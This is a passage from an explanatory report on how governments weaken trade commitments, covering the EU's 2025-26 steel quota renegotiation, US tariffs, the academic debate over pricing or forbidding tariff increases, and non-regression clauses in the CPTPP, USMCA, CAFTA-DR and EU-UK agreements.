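The EU followed that course on 7 October 2025. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2025) asked member governments for authority to negotiate an increase in the bound duties on a long list of steel products to 50%, possibly with quotas at lower rates. The Commission presented the talks as the way to make the new protection compatible with WTO law. It acknowledged that the EU might have to lower duties on other products, or face higher duties abroad if the talks failed. The text of the authorisation, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision authorising the opening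 of negotiations* (2025), is dated 2 December.

EU legislators meanwhile wrote the new limits into law. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation addressing the negative trade-related effects of global overcapacity* (2026) set the yearly quota at 18,345,922 tonnes, about 47% below the previous level. Legislators calculated the quota by applying imports' 2013 share of the EU market, about 13%, to 2024 steel consumption. The duty on imports above the quota doubled to 50%, and the Commission may adjust the total quota only between 14.4 and 22.2 million tonnes. Agence Europe's *Steel safeguard measures* described the new limits as permanent, and the law firm CMS, in *Unprecedented EU Steel Regulation targets global overcapacity*, noted that the EU had adopted them outside the WTO's safeguard rules.

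**Who received compensation.** When the limits took effect on 1 July 2026, EU officials claimed agreements in principle with 13 countries that account for about 70% of the EU's steel trade. The countries included India, Turkey, the UK, South Korea and Brazil. According to Finance.ua's *ЄС скорочує безмитні квоти на сталь для близьких торговельних партнерів на 33%*, the officials said each country was satisfied with its compensation and had ruled out retaliation. The European Commission's *New rules to protect EU steel industry from damaging impacts* (2026) described partners only as "provisionally agreeing to their allocated quotas".

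That announcement mentions no lower duty on any other product, so the compensation seems to have been shares in the steel quota itself. The EU took agreements in principle under Article XXVIII into account when it divided the quota, according to a Commission factsheet reprinted by the steel distributors' federation (EUROMETAL, *EU Steel Measure*). Half the total went only to countries with free-trade agreements, which lost about a third of their duty-free access instead of nearly half. China lost two-thirds of its duty-free access. Ukraine received 1.05 million tonnes, or about 70% of its past trade, according to GMK Center (2026).

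This is a much smaller concession than lowering the duty on shoes in return for raising the one on bicycles. The EU had already fixed the size of the quota, so a larger share for India left less for other exporters, and the EU itself gave up nothing more. Exporters may still have had reason to accept, because scarcer imports tend to raise steel prices inside the EU, and an exporter with a guaranteed share can sell at those prices without paying the duty.

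mitk.am's *Բրազիլիայի բացասական արձագանքը խնդիրներ է առաջացնում ԵՄ պողպատի հետ կնքված համաձայնագրերի համար* (2026) reported that, on the day the duty took effect, Brazil's foreign and trade ministries said there was no compensation agreement with the EU. The Commission replied that talks were continuing. Brazil had been allotted about 227,000 tonnes, plus the chance to compete for quotas open to several countries. The allotment is more than the 156,000 tonnes Brazil sold to the EU in 2024 but less than a third of the 700,000 it sold in 2022, so the size of its loss depends on the base year, as it did in the zinc dispute.

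South Korea's industry minister confirmed a broad understanding that the EU would cut the country's quota of 2.58 million tonnes by less than 46%. SteelOrbis' *Güney Kore planlanan kota revizyonu konusunda AB ile geniş mutabakata vardı* reports that he also said the measure might violate the two sides' free-trade agreement and that Korea could still retaliate. Renegotiation under Article XXVIII changes only what a government has promised in its WTO schedule. If the government has also promised a partner duty-free entry in a free-trade agreement, it must still keep that promise unless the agreement itself allows otherwise.

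**Whether the EU acted too early.** The EU began charging its 50% steel duty while it was still negotiating. Under GATT's non-binding 1980 guidelines, a government that renegotiates in the middle of a three-year period can apply its new duty once it has given notice that all the negotiations have ended. A steel-exporting country that has not agreed could cite the guidelines and the 1984 newsprint ruling to argue that the EU should have waited. Dissatisfied countries have six months to withdraw concessions in return, which gives them until about the end of 2026 if the change of 1 July counts as the start of that period.

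The quota allocation also lasts six months at most, and the Commission must submit a new version to the member states before the end of the year. By mid-November, exporters had used up some of the quotas meant to last until 31 December (Haas, 2026, *EU steel import quotas under FTA-CSQ and FTA-Others exhausted for several products*). Japan and South Korea were asking for larger flat steel quotas, and European steelmakers planned to oppose them (Silva, 2026, *Asian, North African exporters seek EU TRQ adjustments*). On 20 November, the UK and the EU agreed to review every four months their progress on limiting the harm that their measures do to each other's supply chains (SteelOrbis, 2026, *EU and UK agree to strengthen steel trade cooperation*).

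The Commission was less flexible with Ukraine. After Russian airstrikes stopped production at all the major Ukrainian steel plants, the Commission said it planned no new talks about the country's quotas, according to *European Commission won’t renegotiate quotas with Ukraine* (Haas, 2026).

### Safeguards, waivers and security exceptions

The EU's safeguard had given it eight years of protection without a permanent change to its schedule. In exchange, the EU had to accept an expiry date and let exporters keep selling roughly their traditional quantities. Those terms work well for an industry with a temporary problem, but the safeguard was no longer enough once the EU concluded that its problem was permanent.

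A government that receives a waiver gives up some freedom, because the other members can attach conditions. A waiver can also be a step towards renegotiation, as in the early 1990s, when Czechoslovakia used one while renegotiating its schedule with Canada and the United States during its move from central planning to a market economy. The best-known waiver was broader. In 1955 GATT's members allowed the United States to restrict farm imports for as long as its agricultural law required, subject to an annual report, and the waiver lasted until the WTO replaced GATT. It had few direct consequences for the United States, but it weakened the country's case when it later asked other governments to open their own farm markets.

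The security exception requires no vote and no compensation. Article XXI of GATT lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in circumstances such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States invoked it in 2018 for a 25% duty on steel from most of the world, including its allies. The EU and several other members treated the duty as a disguised safeguard and retaliated within months with duties on American goods such as bourbon and motorcycles.

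Some exporters instead made concessions to get relief from the duty. Brazil and South Korea accepted fixed limits on their steel sales in exchange for an exemption (Steel Market Update, 2021). In 2021 the EU agreed to a tariff-rate quota, which let it sell a set amount free of the extra duty, and suspended its retaliation. In a renegotiation under Article XXVIII, the importing country would have owed the exporters compensation for such a limit.

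In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the American security defence. The United States appealed, but the WTO's Appellate Body had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments to it. The rulings therefore never became binding.

### American tariffs since 2025

Since 2025 the United States has raised duties far above its tariff ceilings, which average about 3.4%, without renegotiating them. In April 2025 President Trump used a law on national emergencies to impose a 10% duty on imports from nearly every country, and announced higher rates for dozens of them. He had restored the 25% steel duty for all countries in March under a separate law on national security, and he doubled it for most of them in June.

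China retaliated by raising its duties on American goods to 125% before the two governments agreed a truce in May. It also stopped buying American soybeans for several months. Canada retaliated too, though it later lifted many of its duties. Most other trading partners bargained instead. The EU prepared countermeasures but suspended them, and in July it accepted a 15% duty on most of its exports and promised to abolish its own duties on American industrial goods.

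That outcome is the reverse of an Article XXVIII negotiation, because the government that raised its tariffs received concessions from the exporters it injured. It is strong evidence that what a government must give up to weaken a binding depends on whether the other side is willing to retaliate, which the treaty cannot ensure. It is weaker evidence that other countries could do the same, because few exporters can do without the American market and many of the governments involved also rely on the United States for their defence.

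American importers paid the tariffs at the border, and American soybean farmers lost sales to China. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law did not authorise any tariffs, which opened the way for importers to claim refunds. Within days, the president replaced those duties with a temporary one under another law. The court based its ruling on American law, not on the country's WTO bindings.

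The ruling left the steel duties in place because they rested on the security law. When the EU set its own out-of-quota duty at 50%, it cited the level of steel tariffs in other key markets and the risk that steel shut out of those markets would be diverted to Europe.

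## Whether weakening should be priced or forbidden

The EU expected to compensate its trading partners for its higher steel duty, because Article XXVIII lets a government raise a tariff ceiling without its partners' consent but provides for compensation. A treaty could instead forbid the increase, or allow it only if the exporting countries agree. Lawyers and economists disagree about which rule is best, using terms that legal scholars first developed for domestic disputes over land, noise and pollution.

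### Consent, payment or prohibition

The legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, asked how the law should protect a right after assigning it to someone. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it from the holder, who can refuse. Under a liability rule, anyone may take the right by paying an amount that a public body sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. If the right is inalienable, the holder may not sell it.

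A 5% ceiling on the bicycle duty gives exporting countries a right to sell bicycles at that duty. Under a property rule, the importing government would need their consent to charge 15%. Under a liability rule, it could charge 15% without their consent but would have to pay for the damage. If the right were inalienable, the government could not charge 15% even if every exporting country agreed.

Calabresi and Melamed explain the case for liability rules with the example of a park. A town has 100,000 citizens who would each pay $100 for it, or $10 million in all. The land belongs to 1,000 people who each value their plot at $8,000, or $8 million in all. A sale could benefit everyone, but each owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the $2 million surplus. If enough of them do, the total price passes $10 million and the town gets no park. Under a liability rule, a court sets the price,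 which removes this problem, but the court may get the price wrong. An owner who claims that his plot is worth $12,000 to him may be bluffing or sentimentally attached to it.

### The argument for a price

Schwartz and Sykes (2002) applied this reasoning to trade in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System*. Negotiators, they note, cannot foresee every circumstance in which a government will want to raise a duty. Some increases will benefit the importing government more than they harm the exporting countries, and others won't. If the importing government must compensate the exporting countries for their losses, it will raise the duty only when its gain is larger. The treaty then doesn't have to list acceptable reasons for an increase, and nobody has to check whether the government's reason is sincere.

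Economists call a broken promise an efficient breach when the party that breaks it gains more than the other party loses. Schwartz and Sykes apply the idea both to actual breach and to lawful renegotiation under Article XXVIII.

Suppose a higher bicycle duty is worth 50 to the importing government in a normal year and 100 in a crisis, and costs exporting countries 60 either way. If the government can weaken its promise freely, it raises the duty every year. If it can never weaken its promise, it doesn't raise the duty even in a crisis. If it must pay 60 to weaken its promise, it raises the duty only in a crisis.

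| Rule | Joint result in a normal year | Joint result in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Free weakening | −10 | +40 |
| No weakening at all | 0 | 0 |
| Weakening at a price of 60 | 0 | +40 |

Free weakening does better on average than prohibition if a crisis comes more often than one year in five. The price does at least as well as either, however often a crisis comes.

That result assumes that somebody can measure the 60, that it covers everyone who loses, and that the importing government actually pays. The price is also better than a consent rule only if the parties could not have agreed on the increase during a crisis.

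### How accurate the price has to be

The price need not be exact. At any price between 50 and 100, the importing government would raise the duty only in a crisis, though the exporting countries would bear some of the loss at 55 and make a profit at 80. At 45 the government would raise the duty in normal years too. At 110 it would never raise it, so the price would amount to a prohibition.

In the 1963 poultry case, the European estimate was 27% below the panel's figure and the American estimate was 77% above it. Errors of that size would change the correct price of 60 in the example to about 44 or 106, and either would lead to the wrong decision. The argument for a price therefore depends heavily on having a third party settle the figure.

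Tariff renegotiation gives outsiders only a weak role in setting compensation, since the poultry panel's opinion was advisory. The rules on trade in services are stronger because they let arbitrators set the compensation when a government withdraws a commitment and the talks fail (Pauwelyn 2006, *How Strongly Should We Protect and Enforce International Law?*).

Schwartz and Sykes concede that the harm is hard to measure, which is usually a reason to require consent instead. Calabresi and Melamed go further. They think that when nobody can put an acceptable value on a harm, such as the distress people feel when others sell their kidneys, the law may have to choose between ignoring the harm and forbidding the sale.

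### Losers who are not at the table

Governments negotiate tariffs, but companies and their customers bear most of the consequences. In an ordinary commercial contract, compensation goes to the party that suffered the loss, but a government that raises its duty on bicycles and lowers its duty on shoes in compensation does nothing for bicycle makers. Jackson (2004), in *International Law Status of WTO Dispute Settlement Reports*, gives this as a reason to distrust analogies between treaties and private contracts.

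Bicycle buyers in the importing country also lose, because they pay more. Schwartz and Sykes don't count this loss in full. They measure each government's gains and losses by the political support its officials win or lose, and they assume that producers influence officials more than consumers do. A tariff increase they call "efficient" is therefore efficient for the officials who signed the treaty. If the government's gain of 100 in a crisis leaves out a loss of 50 to bicycle buyers, counting that loss turns the joint gain of 40 into a loss of 10.

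The omission can be large. A 1994 study by the economists Hufbauer and Elliott found that American consumers paid more than six times a manufacturing worker's average annual compensation for each job that special import protection saved. Counting what officials care about makes sense for Schwartz and Sykes's purpose, which was to explain why governments wrote the rules as they did, but it is a weaker basis for recommending the rules to anyone else.

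Calabresi and Melamed suggest that it may be best to forbid a bargain when it harms many outsiders. In their example, a landowner wants to sell to a polluter, and the many neighbours cannot organise to pay him not to. A tax on the sale could in principle cover their losses. But if the tax would have to be so high that no buyer would pay it, a ban is cheaper than setting up a system to calculate the tax.

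### What happens when retaliation is the payment

Governments that raise a tariff rarely pay cash to the countries it hurts. When exporting countries retaliate instead, they harm the importing country's exporters without fully making up their own exporters' losses. Pauwelyn observes that retaliation does not normally compensate a country economically unless its market is large enough to affect world prices.

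The economists Maggi and Staiger made this waste central to their model in *Optimal Design of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Renegotiation* (2011). Suppose the exporting countries can recover their loss of 60 only through retaliation that costs the importing country 90. In a crisis, the importing government still raises the bicycle duty, but it keeps only 10 of its gain of 100. The joint gain falls from 40 to 10.

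A smaller penalty would waste less. Retaliation that costs the importing country 51 is enough to stop it raising the duty in a normal year, when the increase is worth only 50. At the same rate of waste, the exporting countries recover 34 of the 60 they lose. In a crisis, the importing government ends up 49 better off and the exporting countries 26 worse off, so the joint gain is 23. Maggi and Staiger find more generally that when a liability rule is the best choice, the best penalty is less than full compensation. This contradicts the usual theory of efficient breach, in which the injured party should end up no worse off.

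Countries do not always retaliate when a trading partner weakens a commitment. GATT's members authorised retaliation against a breach only once, when the Netherlands complained about American limits on dairy imports. For seven years in a row the Dutch had permission to restrict imports of American grain, but they never used it, and the United States kept its limits. Most of the countries that the American tariffs hit in 2025 did not retaliate either. A system that relies on retaliation leaves a powerful government free to weaken its promises to countries too weak to retaliate.

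### Whether a rule requiring consent would block useful changes

Under a property rule, the importing government could still raise the bicycle duty in a crisis by paying for consent. If it paid the exporting countries 80, each side would gain 20, for a joint gain of 40, the same as with a fixed price. The case for a price over a consent rule therefore depends on such bargains failing.

Schwartz and Sykes think many negotiations over consent to a tariff increase would fail. Because of the MFN rule, a government might need consent from dozens of the WTO's members, which numbered 144 when they wrote. Each would have a reason to hold out for more than its loss. If four exporting countries each lose 15 and each demands 30, the importing government would have to provide 120 in compensation for an increase worth 100 to it, and would give up.

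But a consent rule does not have to give every country a veto. Article XXVIII already limits negotiating rights to a few countries, and a treaty could limit the right of refusal to the same few. Pauwelyn adds that even 150 governments are few compared with the thousands of strangers a driver might injure, and a driver could not negotiate with all of them in advance. Dividing the EU's quotas after Brexit, however, took more than five years even though no partner could veto the change. This supports Schwartz and Sykes' worry about delay, but it also shows that a liability rule does not guarantee speed.

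Maggi and Staiger challenge the premise on other grounds. In their model, the governments of an importing and an exporting country choose a rule before they know how much political pressure for protection there will be. They can renegotiate afterwards, but any payment between them wastes resources. They do best with a property rule, which they never need to renegotiate, if they are fairly sure in advance whether free trade will be worth keeping, and with a liability rule if they are very unsure.

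In the model, renegotiation under a well-chosen rule always leads to freer trade. Suppose the penalty is 51, as in the earlier example, and that in one year the higher duty is worth 55 to the importing government. That government would gain 4 by raising the duty and accepting the retaliation, while the exporting country would lose 26. The exporting country can limit its loss to slightly more than 6 by making a concession worth slightly more than 4 to the importing government, which then keeps the duty at 5%.

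If arranging that bargain cost 30, neither side would bother. The duty would go up, and the two countries together would lose 22. A rule forbidding the increase would have avoided the loss. Maggi and Staiger therefore find that a higher cost of renegotiating favours property rules. The standard view since Calabresi and Melamed has been that difficult bargaining favours liability rules, and it would hold in Maggi and Staiger's model too if governments could pay each other without waste.

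This finding shows that slow or expensive bargaining is not by itself a reason to prefer a price. It does not settle the dispute with Schwartz and Sykes, because the model has only one exporting country, so nobody can hold out for a share of what other exporters would get. The basic version also assumes that the parties agree on the size of the loss.

The countries' relative bargaining power also affects which rule is better. In the 2011 version, greater bargaining power for the importing country strengthens the case for a property rule, because under a liability rule that country could extract larger payments for keeping its duty low. In Maggi and Staiger's 2015 article, unequal bargaining power in general strengthens the case for a property rule.

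### Jackson's case that a promise is a duty

John Jackson, a leading scholar of trade law, rejected the idea that a government that loses a WTO dispute can offer compensation or accept retaliation instead of complying. Under the WTO's agreement on dispute settlement, both are temporary, neither is preferred to full compliance, and a ruling stays under review until the government complies. If a measure harms another member without breaking any rule, the agreement expressly states that the government has no obligation to withdraw it. Jackson reasons that the drafters would not have needed to say so unless governments normally did have that obligation.

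Schwartz and Sykes reply that "preferred" is a weak word for a legal duty. A government can violate the agreement indefinitely as long as it tolerates retaliation equal to the harm. In a dispute over the EU's banana imports, the United States argued that its retaliation did not have to match its losses because the aim was to force compliance. The arbitrators refused to allow punitive measures. Schwartz and Sykes argue that the members would have allowed harsher penalties if they had wanted to compel compliance.

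Jackson has the better reading of the text, and a limited remedy does not prove that a government is permitted to break the rules. The American lawyer Judith Bello had started the exchange in 1996 by commenting that WTO rules were not "binding" in the traditional sense. She later agreed with Jackson that they were binding even where nobody could enforce them.

His view is also compatible with a price for weakening. Article XXVIII shows that a treaty can forbid breach and still let governments weaken their commitments lawfully, at a price. The price works better if breach stays forbidden, because otherwise a government could lose less by breaching than by renegotiating. A government that loses a case gets a reasonable period to comply, and the injured countries cannot retaliate for harm done before that period ends.

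Schwartz and Sykes answer that renegotiating tariffs can't solve every problem. For example, the EU banned beef from cattle raised with growth hormones and lost the resulting WTO case. A higher duty on all beef would not have replaced the ban, which applied only to beef from hormone-treated cattle. This is a fair objection to relying on Article XXVIII alone, but a treaty could also let members renegotiate rules other than tariffs.

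Some of Jackson's policy arguments also apply to renegotiation. The agreement on dispute settlement calls "security and predictability" central to the system, and he argues that millions of traders rely on them when deciding what to produce and where to sell it. He also warns that an option to pay favours rich countries. A large economy can offer many other concessions in exchange for a higher duty, while a small exporting country may have little to withdraw in response.

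A government may also want to limit its own future choices. Calabresi and Melamed compare a bill of rights to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, since people sometimes forbid themselves a choice they expect to be tempted by. A finance minister may sign a tariff ceiling so that she can later refuse the bicycle industry a higher duty. If the treaty lets her exceed the ceiling for a price, the industry can press her to pay it, and the cost may fall on shoemakers who were not involved. Schwartz and Sykes would count strong lobbying as part of the government's gain from the higher duty, but the minister might see it as the danger she signed the treaty to avoid.

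### Pauwelyn's middle position

Pauwelyn rejects both extremes, which he calls European absolutism and American voluntarism. He thinks governments should protect different promises to different degrees. In his account, international law normally works by a property rule, so a state may escape an obligation only if the states it is owed to agree. A few fundamental rules are inalienable, and renegotiating tariff ceilings is an exception that follows a liability rule.

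He also separates the rule that protects a promise from the penalty for violating it. The EU needed other members' consent to be released from the rules that its hormone ban violated. When it kept the ban without their consent, they could lawfully do no more than retaliate in proportion to their losses. On this account, Jackson is right that the EU was obliged to comply unless released, and Schwartz and Sykes are right that it risked only proportionate retaliation if it didn't.

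Pauwelyn's reasons for requiring consent include the difficulty of valuing losses, the need for credible commitments and inequalities of power. He also gives reasons for allowing payment instead, including incomplete treaties and the weak democratic approval of some international rules. He argues that making it easier to escape an obligation can persuade states to join a treaty and stay in it.

### The effect on first promises

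The rule on weakening also affects what governments promise in the first place. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that escape clauses make trade agreements easier to reach when governments are unsure about future political pressure. Using the clause has to carry a penalty, or governments would use it constantly, but the penalty must be small enough that in a real emergency they use the clause instead of abandoning the agreement.

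The bicycle example shows why. Suppose a crisis comes one year in five, and other countries offer the importing government lower duties, worth 55 a year to it, for keeping its bicycle duty at 5%. If it can never raise the duty, the promise costs it 50 in a normal year and 100 in a crisis, an average of 60 a year, so it refuses. If it can raise the duty by paying 60, the promise costs it only 60 in a crisis and 52 on average, so it accepts. The exporting countries lose nothing if they actually receive the 60. If they expect to receive less, the promise is worth less to them and they will offer less for it.

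If rigid rules make governments cautious, one would expect them to set tariff ceilings well above the duties they charge, and many do. According to WTO tariff statistics from shortly before 2025, India's ceilings averaged about 50% and its applied duties about 17%. Brazil's averages were about 31% and 12%. The 1999 WTO study found proportionally even wider gaps for farm products in Kenya and Bangladesh. The EU and the United States left themselves almost no room. Both averages were about 5% in the EU and between 3% and 4% in the United States.

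These figures show that many governments value the freedom to raise duties without compensating anyone. They are poor evidence that a strict rule on weakening caused the gap, because all these governments could use Article XXVIII. The difference between India and the EU must have other causes, such as the leeway developing countries had in the Uruguay Round and how hard trading partners pushed for lower ceilings. The figures do suggest that letting governments raise their ceilings in return for compensation is not enough to make them promise low ones.

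A ceiling far above the applied duty still rules out extreme increases, but it may do little to make future promises easier. Schwartz and Sykes argue that once a trade agreement exposes a protected industry to foreign competition, the industry shrinks and has less reason to lobby for protection, so governments can go further in the next round of negotiations. A high ceiling that leaves the applied duty unchanged does not start this process because it does not expose the industry to more competition.

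Free-trade agreements offer a better comparison because they usually contain no equivalent of Article XXVIII. A government that wants to restore a duty permanently generally has to get its partner's consent or leave the agreement. Governments still promise zero duties on most products in these agreements, which counts against the idea that rigid rules always produce shallow promises. But they leave out products they consider too sensitive, as South Korea did with rice in its agreement with the United States. When promises are hard to weaken, governments may still make deep ones on most goods but make none on the goods where they most expect trouble.

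## Clauses that forbid lowering a standard

Besides covering tariffs, many free-trade agreements limit how far a government may restrict foreign investors, and some limit how far it may cut protections for workers or the environment. Negotiators often write these limits as clauses that forbid lowering a standard. How much such a clause prevents depends on the level it protects and on what a complaining country must prove.

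### Raising and lowering a foreign-ownership cap

Suppose a country caps foreign ownership of a rail freight company at 49%. It signs a trade agreement, later raises the cap to 60%, and then wants to lower it again.

Under a standstill clause, the country may return to 49%, the level when the clause took effect, but may not go down to 40%. Under a ratchet clause, it may not even go down to 59%, because its decision to allow 60% set a new minimum. A non-regression clause fixed at 49% would also let the country return to that level. If the clause covered only changes that affect trade or investment, the country could even go below 49% unless another government proved such an effect. Such an effect would be easy to prove for an ownership cap, but it can be very hard to prove for a law on union rights.

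The *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (CPTPP, 2018), whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Viet Nam, has used both a ratchet and a standstill. DFAT's *Investment*, the Australian foreign ministry's copy of the investment chapter, lists the obligations involved. A government must treat investors from other members no worse than it treats its own investors or those of any other country. It may not impose certain conditions on them, such as buying local goods, or require their senior managers to have a particular nationality.

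A 49% cap treats foreign investors worse than domestic ones. Each government therefore listed in Annex I the existing national laws it wanted to keep, and Article 9.12 exempts them. The exemption also covers an amendment if the law remains at least as compatible with the obligations as it was "immediately before the amendment". This wording creates the ratchet, because once a government has raised its cap to 60%, a cut to 55% makes the law less compatible than it was just before the cut. The amended law then loses its exemption and breaches the agreement, and a foreign investor who suffers a loss as a result can usually take the government to arbitration.

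Viet Nam negotiated a softer rule for its first three years. Under an annex, each amendment was compared with the law "as it existed at the date of entry into force", which turned the ratchet into a standstill. Viet Nam's list in the CPTPP includes caps of 49% on foreign ownership in rail freight and inland waterway transport. If it had raised the rail freight cap to 60% in 2020, it could have restored 49% in 2021 after giving the other members 90 days' notice. It could not have withdrawn the benefit from investors who had already acted on it, for example by putting in capital or applying for a permit. A foreign company that had bought 60% of a freight operator would have kept its stake, while newcomers would have faced the 49% cap.

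The members left themselves large exemptions. Each could list whole sectors in Annex II and may introduce new restrictions in them at any time, although it may not use these to force existing foreign investors to sell their investments because of their nationality. Governments may also favour domestic companies when they buy goods or give subsidies. Members could therefore exclude the subjects that worried them, as South Korea did with rice.

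The members can also change the annexes by amending the agreement, but all of them must approve. Every other member can therefore veto a change that one member wants, which makes the ratchet a property rule in Calabresi and Melamed's terms.

### Labour law and effects on trade

It is easy to tell whether an ownership cap has gone up or down, but harder to tell whether a labour or environmental law has become weaker. Negotiators usually protect these laws with non-regression clauses that apply only when trade or investment is involved.

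The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, forbids each government to "waive or otherwise derogate from" its labour laws "in a manner affecting trade or investment between the Parties". The ban applies everywhere if the change conflicts with a basic right, such as the freedom to form a union. For minimum wages, working hours and workplace safety, it covers only special areas such as export-processing zones. The environmental clause forbids a government to weaken its environmental laws in order to encourage trade or investment, so a complaining country has to show that the government acted for that purpose.

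A government can also lower a standard by leaving its law unchanged but not enforcing it. The USMCA has a separate clause on non-enforcement. The same clause appeared earlier in the agreement between the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic (CAFTA-DR), and led to the first labour ruling under any free-trade agreement.

### The case against Guatemala

In 2008 American and Guatemalan unions complained to the US government that Guatemala was letting employers ignore its labour laws. The United States requested a panel in 2011, then delayed the case while the two governments negotiated an enforcement plan. It restarted the case in September 2014 because Guatemala had not carried out key parts of the plan. The International Labor Rights Forum's *Wrong Turn for Workers’ Rights* points out that the panel ruled in June 2017, nine years after the unions complained.

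The United States had to prove that Guatemala had failed to enforce its labour laws effectively "through a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction". It also had to prove that this conduct affected trade between the parties and took place after the agreement came into force.

The two governments disagreed about the trade requirement. Guatemala argued that the United States had to show that there was an actual effect on trade, that Guatemala had intended it, and that it reached trade among all seven members. The United States argued that any failure to enforce labour law against an exporter alters competition, because it saves the exporter money.

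The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel's *Final Report of the Panel* (2017) rejected two readings of "affecting trade". The first required proof that prices or sales had changed. But an employer that saves on labour may keep the money as profit, leaving both unchanged. Even if they do change, the figures that would prove it are usually in the employer's own files, which the panel had no power to obtain. The second reading counted every saving, so the words "affecting trade" would have added very little. The panel instead asked whether the failure gave some competitive advantage to an employer engaged in trade between the members. The complaining country did not have to measure the advantage, and the panel was willing to infer it from the circumstances.

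The United States proved that Guatemala had failed to secure compliance with court orders involving 74 workers at eight worksites, according to the conclusion quoted in *The CAFTA Guatemala Labor Panel Report* (2017), a trade-law blog post. The panel then looked for a competitive advantage at each site.

| Employer | What Guatemala failed to enforce | Did the panel find an advantage in trade? |
|---|---|---|
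| Four stevedoring companies at one port | Court orders to remedy unlawful dismissals | No. Nothing showed that exporters paid less for loading |
| Fribo (clothing) | Reinstatement of 15 workers for about three months, and back pay for seven | No. Nothing showed the effect on other workers' ability to organise |
| Alianza (clothing) | Reinstatement of one worker | No. One dismissal was not enough to infer an effect |
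| Solesa (rubber) | Reinstatement of two workers | No. Too little showed that the company exported to other members |
| Avandia (clothing) | Reinstatement of nine union leaders | Yes |

When workers at Avandia tried to begin collective bargaining, the company dismissed the entire provisional committee of their new union. A court ordered Avandia to reinstate all nine members, but nine months later only two had returned, to lesser jobs. The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel had no direct evidence of how this affected the rest of the workforce, but it inferred that Avandia did not have to worry about a union for a substantial period.

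That finding was not enough for the United States to win. The same conduct had to both form a sustained or recurring course and affect trade, and a single case is not a recurring course. The panel assumed for the sake of argument that the eight failures together did form one, but it found no evidence that the eight together had affected trade, for instance by convincing other employers that they could break the law safely. The complaint therefore failed. A second complaint, about poor labour inspections, also failed. Most of the events it alleged took place after the United States had requested the panel, so the panel could not consider them.

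In the International Labor Rights Forum's *Labor Experts Censure “Wrong Turn” in CAFTA Arbitration Decision* (2018), three labour-law experts concluded that the panel "got it wrong". Gluer (2025) criticises the evidence the panel asked for. In her view, the panel adopted a test based on the conditions of competition and then applied it as if it were deciding an anti-dumping case. For example, it accepted that the clothing companies had avoided paying back pay, but ruled against the United States on this point because nobody could say how large the sums were relative to total labour costs.

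She is right about the cost figures, since the employers held them. The panel is easier to defend on the union evidence. It said that organisers could have described how the dismissals affected their work, and the United States produced no such statement for the clothing companies.

The USMCA made the trade requirement easier to meet by requiring panels to presume that a failure to enforce labour law affects trade or investment unless the accused government shows otherwise. Under that rule, Guatemala would have had to disprove the effect, because the three Guatemalan clothing companies all exported to other members. The United States would still have had to prove a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction.

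### Later rulings

As of October 2025, the Guatemala ruling was still the only detailed interpretation of "in a manner affecting trade". In 2021 another panel heard an EU complaint that South Korea's union law did not respect freedom of association. South Korea argued that the EU had shown no link to trade, but the panel held that South Korea's promise to respect basic labour rights did not require one. The ruling shows that a promise to meet an international standard can apply without a link to trade. It does not interpret a non-regression clause, because the panel did not have to decide whether South Korea had lowered its own standard.

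The EU's Court of Justice also applied a ban on regression in 2021, in a case about how Malta appoints judges. It held that a member state may not change its laws in a way that reduces protection of the rule of law. The court upheld Malta's system because a 2016 reform had made appointments more independent. It could compare the old and new systems directly, without asking whether anyone had gained a commercial advantage.

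### The EU–UK agreement

When the UK left the EU, European negotiators feared that it would lower its standards to help British companies compete. The EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement forbids either side from weakening its labour, environmental or climate protections, in a way that affects trade or investment, below their levels at the end of the post-Brexit transition on 31 December 2020. Because that date is fixed, the clause works like a standstill.

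For greenhouse gases, the agreement protects a fixed target. The treaty text in Travers Smith's *TCA level playing field provisions on environment and climate change* sets the EU's level at its target of cutting emissions by 40% by 2030, and the UK's at its share of that target. Each side must also have an effective system of carbon pricing that covers electricity, heat, industry and aviation. The EU has since raised its target to 55%. It could return to 40% without violating the clause, whereas a ratchet would hold it to 55%. The agreement commits both sides only to "continue to strive" to increase their protections.

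Most environmental law has no single target to compare. The agreement protects the level that a party's law provides "overall", so a government might be able to relax one rule on water pollution if it tightened another. This leaves room for reform but makes weakening harder to prove.

The labour clause is easier to use than CAFTA-DR's in at least one respect. Ortino (2022), in *Protecting Workers' Rights using the EU UK TCA*, a study for Britain's Trades Union Congress, argues that even a single breach could support a case, so a complaint like the one about Avandia would not fail for lack of a recurring pattern. The complaining side would still have to prove an effect on trade or investment.

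If the two sides disagree, either can request consultations and then a panel of experts. A government that loses must change its law to comply, though not necessarily in the way the panel recommends. If it does nothing, the other side may suspend obligations of its own, up to the value of the harm. A government that weakens a standard despite the ban may therefore face only proportionate retaliation.

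Neither side had brought such a case by October 2025. The EU raised concerns about a since-repealed British law from 2023 that let employers require some staff to work during strikes. The law covered services such as ambulances, schools and railways, few of which compete with European companies. The EU would probably have had to argue that more reliable services lowered costs for British exporters. The United States made the same kind of argument about stevedoring in Guatemala and lost.

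**Rebalancing.** The agreement also covers cases in which neither side has lowered a standard. Suppose the EU makes its steelmakers capture their carbon emissions, which adds €50 to the cost of a tonne, while British rules stay the same. The UK has kept its promise, but its steelmakers now have a cost advantage. Under Article 411, if "significant divergences" in labour, environmental, climate or subsidy rules have a material impact on trade or investment, the side that suffers may respond with measures of its own, most likely tariffs.

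The measures must be strictly necessary, proportionate and based on reliable evidence. The EU would first have to notify and consult the UK. It could act five days after the consultations ended, unless the UK asked for an arbitration tribunal, which would have 30 days to rule. If either side used such measures often, or kept one in place for a year, either could demand a review of the agreement's trade provisions. If one side then sought an amendment and the two could not agree on one within a year, either could end those provisions.

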